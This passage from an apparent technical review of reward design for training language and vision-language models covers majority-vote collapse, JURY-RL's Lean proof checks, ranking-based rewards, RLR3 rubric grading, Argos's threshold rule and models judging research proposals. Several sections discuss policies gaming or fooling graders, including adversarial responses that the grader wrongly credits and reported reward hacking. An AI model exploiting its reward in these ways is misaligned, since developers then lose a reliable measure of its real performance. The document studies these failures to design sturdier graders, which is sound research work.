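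Sarch and colleagues found that training had to include open-ended tasks, which need a judge, to preserve the model's ability to chat about images. The starting model scored 64.8 on captioning and instruction following, and Vero's version scored 72.1. OpenMMReasoner, which other researchers trained from the same starting model with a focus on visual mathematics, scored 47.8. The rewards may not fully explain OpenMMReasoner's lower score, because it also learned from 874,000 examples written by a stronger model. Vero's score may be somewhat inflated, since Qwen3-32B also graded the benchmarks that needed a text judge.

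### When the majority is wrong

Gupta and Joshi describe a collapse under majority voting in which rollout accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. Several methods delay such a collapse without outside information, but none of them can correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, add an outside check of one answer per question. Each training step uses 128 mathematics problems, and each problem goes through four stages:

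1. The policy writes eight answers, and the most common one becomes the candidate.
2. A 32-billion-parameter model translates the problem and the candidate into a formal statement in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It makes up to eight attempts, and a second model checks which translation keeps the original meaning.
3. A third model tries up to 16 times to prove the statement and stops at the first proof that Lean accepts.
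4. If a proof succeeds, every answer that matches the candidate gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0. If no proof succeeds, a fallback rule sets the rewards.

The fallback has to avoid rewarding an unproved majority without giving all eight answers the same reward, which would waste the group. Let $\alpha$ be the share of the group that gave the majority answer. For each of the remaining answers, let $z_i$ be the share of the other remaining answers that agree with it, and let $\bar z$ be the average of these shares. The rewards are

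$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\,\alpha + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority answer} \\ \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z) + c\,\alpha^2 & \text{for the others} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ sets the penalty on the majority. Chen and colleagues used $c = 0.01$. The rewards of a group always add up to zero.

Suppose four answers form the majority, three agree on a second answer and one stands alone. The three have $z_i = 2/3$, the lone answer has 0, and the average is 0.5. The rewards are then −0.0025 for the majority, 0.086 for the second answer and −0.248 for the lone one, and GRPO turns these into advantages of −0.02, 0.84 and −2.42. With these settings, the rule hardly discourages the majority and mainly pushes the policy toward the second answer, which is also unproved.

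The push is stronger if seven answers agree and one differs. The lone answer then gets the maximum advantage of 2.65, whatever the value of $c$, because GRPO's normalization removes $c$. This helps if the majority is wrong. But the Lean pipeline certified only 88.0% of right answers, so about one right candidate in eight goes to the fallback, which then favors the wrong answers.

The results were still good. These are averages over nine benchmarks in mathematics, code, instruction following and general knowledge:

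| Model | Before training | Majority vote | 72B judge | JURY-RL | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.95 | 32.64 | 33.98 | 35.40 | 35.56 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 28.01 | 30.92 | 30.88 | 31.85 | 31.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.48 | 41.42 | 41.61 | 43.90 | 43.90 |

The two methods tied overall on the largest model but differed on individual benchmarks. Training with the answer key did better on the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions (18.3% against 13.8%, and 11.3% against 7.5%), while JURY-RL did better on MMLU-Pro (50.0% against 45.1%). When the models had several attempts at each mathematics problem, JURY-RL scored 1.6 to 4.1 points higher than answer-key training on all three models. It seems to avoid much of the narrowing that ordinary majority voting causes.

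The evidence for the fallback rule is weaker. Replacing it with a reward of zero for all eight answers lowered scores by 0.7 to 1.9 points. Another variant rewarded the majority even after a failed proof, and scored only 28.3, 30.6 and 34.2 on the three models. Chen and colleagues attribute the low scores to the reinforcement of unproved answers. However, this variant gives the majority a reward of 1 whether or not the proof succeeds, so by the paper's formula it is the same as plain majority voting, which scored up to 7.3 points higher. If the same reward can produce such different scores, the fallback's gain of one or two points may be due to chance.

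The check also accepts some wrong answers, because Lean guarantees only that the proof is valid for the formal statement, and the statement can misrepresent the problem. Of the candidates the pipeline accepted in training, 84.5% were right, compared with 75.9% of those accepted by the judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, the judge rejected fewer right answers, accepting 96.1% of them. The first model produced a usable formal statement for 95.4% of MATH-500 problems but only 66.7% of AIME 2025 problems, so coverage drops on hard problems, where wrong majorities are most common.

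JURY-RL saves labels but not computing time. Early in training, a step took about 300 seconds, compared with 180 seconds when the judge graded the majority answer and 100 seconds with an answer key. The pipeline's three models also need about 190 GB of memory for their parameters. The software stores every verdict, so steps get faster as training revisits problems and the policy repeats its answers.

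Labeling some of the questions is an alternative to using proofs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which labeling 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted particular problems, but not when they chose problems at random. This may be because random labels miss most of the errors. Suppose the majority is wrong on 30% of questions. Labeling a random fifth of all questions would correct a fifth of those errors and leave wrong answers on 24% of questions. If every label went to a question with a wrong majority, only 10% would remain wrong. But a developer doesn't know which questions these are, and a close vote is an imperfect guide because a decisive majority can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi do not describe how the researchers chose which problems to target.

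Even an unreliable check can improve a vote. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, only 25% to 39% of the answers the verifier approved were right. Giving approved answers more weight still beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. If one answer in ten is right, for example, an approval with 30% precision triples the chance that an answer is right. Discarding every unapproved answer made the results worse, probably because it threw away too many right answers.

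### Right answers with reasoning that contradicts them

An answer key cannot help when the final answer is right but the reasoning does not support it. *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which a model's reasoning arrives at −11 but its final answer is 10, which is correct.

Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on questions about images and rewarded it only for correct final answers. Between steps 60 and 140, the share of responses whose reasoning and answer disagreed rose from 6% to 19%. They also tracked reliability-conditioned accuracy, which counts an answer only if it is right and a judge model finds the reasoning consistent with it. This measure peaked at about 51% within the first 30 steps and then fell, while ordinary accuracy kept improving.

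The remedy was to have a judge compare the right answers with one another. After the checker has removed the wrong answers, gpt-oss-20b reads the remaining ones together and ranks them, with ties allowed. If $n$ answers are right, answer $i$ ranks above $b_i$ of them and ties with $t_i$, its score and total reward are

$$s_i = \frac{b_i + \tfrac12 t_i}{n-1}, \qquad R_i = 1 + s_i - \bar s$$

where $\bar s$ is the average score of the right answers. If one of four right answers is best, two tie and one is worst, their scores are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. A wrong answer always gets 0. If only one answer is right, the judge has nothing to compare it with and its reward stays at 1.

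Jia and colleagues compared this method with two others that score each response separately, a model that grades every reasoning step and the same gpt-oss-20b giving a score from 0 to 1:

| Training | Accuracy | Reliability-conditioned accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| Checker only | 53.6% | 47.4% |
| Checker and step-by-step reward model | 49.1% | 46.8% |
| Checker and separate judge scores | 53.8% | 52.3% |
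| Checker and ranking of right answers | 55.9% | 54.7% |

Of the 7.3-point gain over checker-only training, 2.3 points come from higher accuracy. The other 5 come from fewer cases of inconsistent reasoning behind a right answer, so they depend on the judge model that measured consistency. The 2.3 points are firmer evidence because they are based on whether the final answers were right.

Ranking needs one judge call per question instead of one per answer. Its rewards also varied less when Jia and colleagues graded the same responses repeatedly, with an average variance of 0.016, compared with 0.026 when answers were scored separately. Part of this difference may arise because wrong answers always get a ranking reward of zero. The exact conversion from ranks to scores mattered little, as four versions gave results within 1.5 points of one another.

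The judge is not given the image. It can detect that a calculation ends in −11 while the stated answer is 10, but it cannot check whether the model read the picture correctly. To test that, a developer still needs a second answer generated from the description, stored facts about the picture, or a judge that can read images accurately.

### Criteria that no rule can test

Rules can check only part of some tasks. For a question about a chart, a rule can check the final number and each value that the model reads, but not whether the explanation makes sense. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces RLR3, a method that chooses the grader separately for each criterion in a rubric.

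If a criterion concerns a value, such as a number, a time or the position of a box, a language model extracts the value from the response and a program compares it with the target. The language model is not given the target, so it cannot copy it. The other criteria go to a judge, which compares the response with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1. The judge is not given the image, because it might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit the response with it. In the team's training data for its grading model, a program could check 61% of the criteria, and 85% of the questions had at least one such criterion.

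Some criteria are essential, such as a correct final answer. A response gets no reward if it fails one of these or only partly meets two or more of them, however well it does on the rest.

Yu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on three datasets and compared RLR3 with a reward for the final answer alone. Across 15 benchmarks, RLR3 averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on the three datasets, while the final-answer reward averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. Before training, the model scored 73.5, so rewarding the final answer alone achieved most of the improvement. For each run, they reported the checkpoint that scored best on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates both methods' scores.

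The team also tested the grader on 1,000 responses written to fool it or to leave out something essential. The table shows the share of criteria that it wrongly credited:

| Setting | No final answer | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| RLR3 | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Grader sees the image | 14.1% | 18.7% |
| Extractor sees the target | 15.7% | 22.4% |
| No program, judge grades every criterion | 15.1% | 21.2% |

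On ordinary responses, accuracy was about 95% in all four settings, so a normal accuracy test would have missed these differences. The program helps, but it relies on a language model to extract the value it compares. On adversarial responses, the grader wrongly credited 21.4% of the criteria it checked by program and 13.7% of those it judged. A policy may therefore be able to exploit the extraction step even if the comparison makes no mistakes. The two rates don't show that judging is safer, because the criteria differ.

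It is hard to say how accurate the judge must be for the remaining criteria. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. But in experiments by Plesner and colleagues, a policy improved a lot with a judge that agreed with frontier models on only 78% of criteria. The accuracy figures are not comparable across tasks, and neither study accounts for how easily the policy can exploit the judge's errors.

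How the rubrics are written also matters. The survey describes an experiment in which rubrics written using reference answers led to a HealthBench score of 35.9, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. A stored answer can therefore help with an open-ended question even if no rule could check a response against it. Yu and colleagues also name the rubrics as a possible bottleneck, because frontier models write them before training and the training loop doesn't improve them.

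### Counting a judge's points only behind a checker

Groupwise ranking and RLR3 both prevent a response from making up for a wrong answer with points from the judge. Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, write this rule as a simple formula. Their grader, Argos, scores the answer ($R_{\text{acc}}$), whether the objects mentioned in the reasoning are where the response places them ($R_{\text{ground}}$), and whether the reasoning supports the answer ($R_{\text{reason}}$). The reward is

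$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{acc}} & \text{if } R_{\text{acc}} < \tau \\[4pt] \dfrac{w_A R_{\text{acc}} + w_G R_{\text{ground}} + w_R R_{\text{reason}}}{w_A+w_G+w_R} & \text{if } R_{\text{acc}} \ge \tau \end{cases}$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and the $w$ terms are weights.

The earlier question about a chart of quarterly sales, with 25 as the reference answer, shows what the threshold does. Suppose that the policy writes four responses, the three weights are equal, and each response gets the same score for grounding as for reasoning. The last three columns give the GRPO advantages under different rewards:

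| Response | Checker | Judge | Checker only | Plain average | With the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, sound reasoning | 1 | 0.9 | +1.00 | +1.39 | +1.51 |
| 25, but the reasoning arrives at 20 | 1 | 0.2 | +1.00 | −0.23 | +0.30 |
| 20, fluent but misreads a bar | 0 | 0.9 | −1.00 | +0.23 | −0.90 |
| 30, hardly any reasoning | 0 | 0.2 | −1.00 | −1.39 | −0.90 |

With a plain average, the second response scores (1 + 0.2 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.47 and the third scores (0 + 0.9 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60. Training would then make the fluent wrong answer more likely and the poorly argued right answer less likely. With the threshold, the third response scores 0. Both right answers have positive advantages, and the well-argued one's is much larger.

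The threshold only protects against wrong answers. Suppose all eight answers to an easy question are right, and the judge gives seven of them 0.9 and one 0.8. With a checker alone, this group would have no effect on training. With the judge's points, the answer scored 0.8 gets an advantage of −2.65, because GRPO divides by the group's very small standard deviation. As the policy improves, more groups look like this, and the judge's preferences for length or style have more influence on training. Leaving out the division, as Dr. GRPO does, would keep the advantages as small as the differences in score.

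The first score must also be reliable. Argos uses exact matching or a numerical tolerance where it can, but for free-form answers a language model sets $R_{\text{acc}}$ to 1 or 0. That verdict determines whether other models' points count, so a policy that learns to fool the language model gets past the threshold.

Rules can also lower a judge's score without deciding the whole reward. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write small software tools and then use them. A judge scores the quality of each tool. A program halves that score if the tool's code and description specify different inputs, and the score becomes −0.5 if the code contains a syntax error. A separate reward measures whether the tool leads to right answers on 16 new questions, which exposes tools that fail even when the judge rates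 them highly.

A judge can also be used only for groups in which no answer passes the checker, so the checker gives every answer the same reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that used a model to grade reasoning steps only in such groups. This avoided the reward hacking that occurred when the same model supplied the whole reward.

### What developers disclose about their graders

It is hard to tell how widely developers use such combinations. Sarch and colleagues point out that the strongest visual reasoning models were trained with undisclosed reward designs. Alibaba, for example, has released the weights of Qwen3-VL but not the code or data for its reinforcement learning.

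The more detailed accounts follow a similar pattern, with rules wherever an answer can be checked and models for the rest:

| System | What rules grade | What models grade |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Reasoning tasks | Helpfulness and safety |
| Gnani.AI's released model (2026) | All reinforcement learning tasks | – |
| Vero (Princeton University) | Nine of ten answer types | Open-ended responses |
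| RLR3 (Huawei) | Criteria about a value | All other criteria |
| Tool-writing agent (Appier and National Taiwan University) | Format and syntax | Tool quality, and whether answers are equivalent |

The first two rows describe models that companies released, while the last two describe research by company teams, which may differ from how those companies train their products. The tool-writing agent comes closest to grading itself. Tam and colleagues use a copy of the policy as the judge and update that copy periodically, so the judge improves with the policy but does not change at every step. The questions with known answers provide a check that does not depend on the judge's assessment of the tool.

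### Judgments that still need people

All of these combinations rely on the judge to recognize good work, which current models cannot do reliably on some tasks. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. On 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

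With 92 pairs, the 95% interval for the model's accuracy is about 50% to 70%, so the model may have done little better than guessing. On a choice between two options, 60% accuracy corresponds to a $J$ of 0.20, and 77% corresponds to 0.54. Rewards from this judge would favor the better proposal weakly at best.

Newer models did no better in a rerun that Sarah Wang published in November 2026. Two scored near chance and one, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored below it. $J$ is zero at chance and negative below it, so such a judge would be useless or harmful as a source of reward. These models' other abilities have improved quickly, so general progress is not enough reason to trust a model to judge research.

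People are far from perfect graders of such proposals. If three experts each agreed with the labels 77% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would agree about 87% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, since experts can share mistaken views.

A person does not have to grade every rollout. A developer who trains a model to write research proposals could train a reward model on experts' comparisons, as Christiano and colleagues did for simulated robots. The experts would need to keep comparing samples of the model's latest proposals to prevent it from learning to exploit the reward model.
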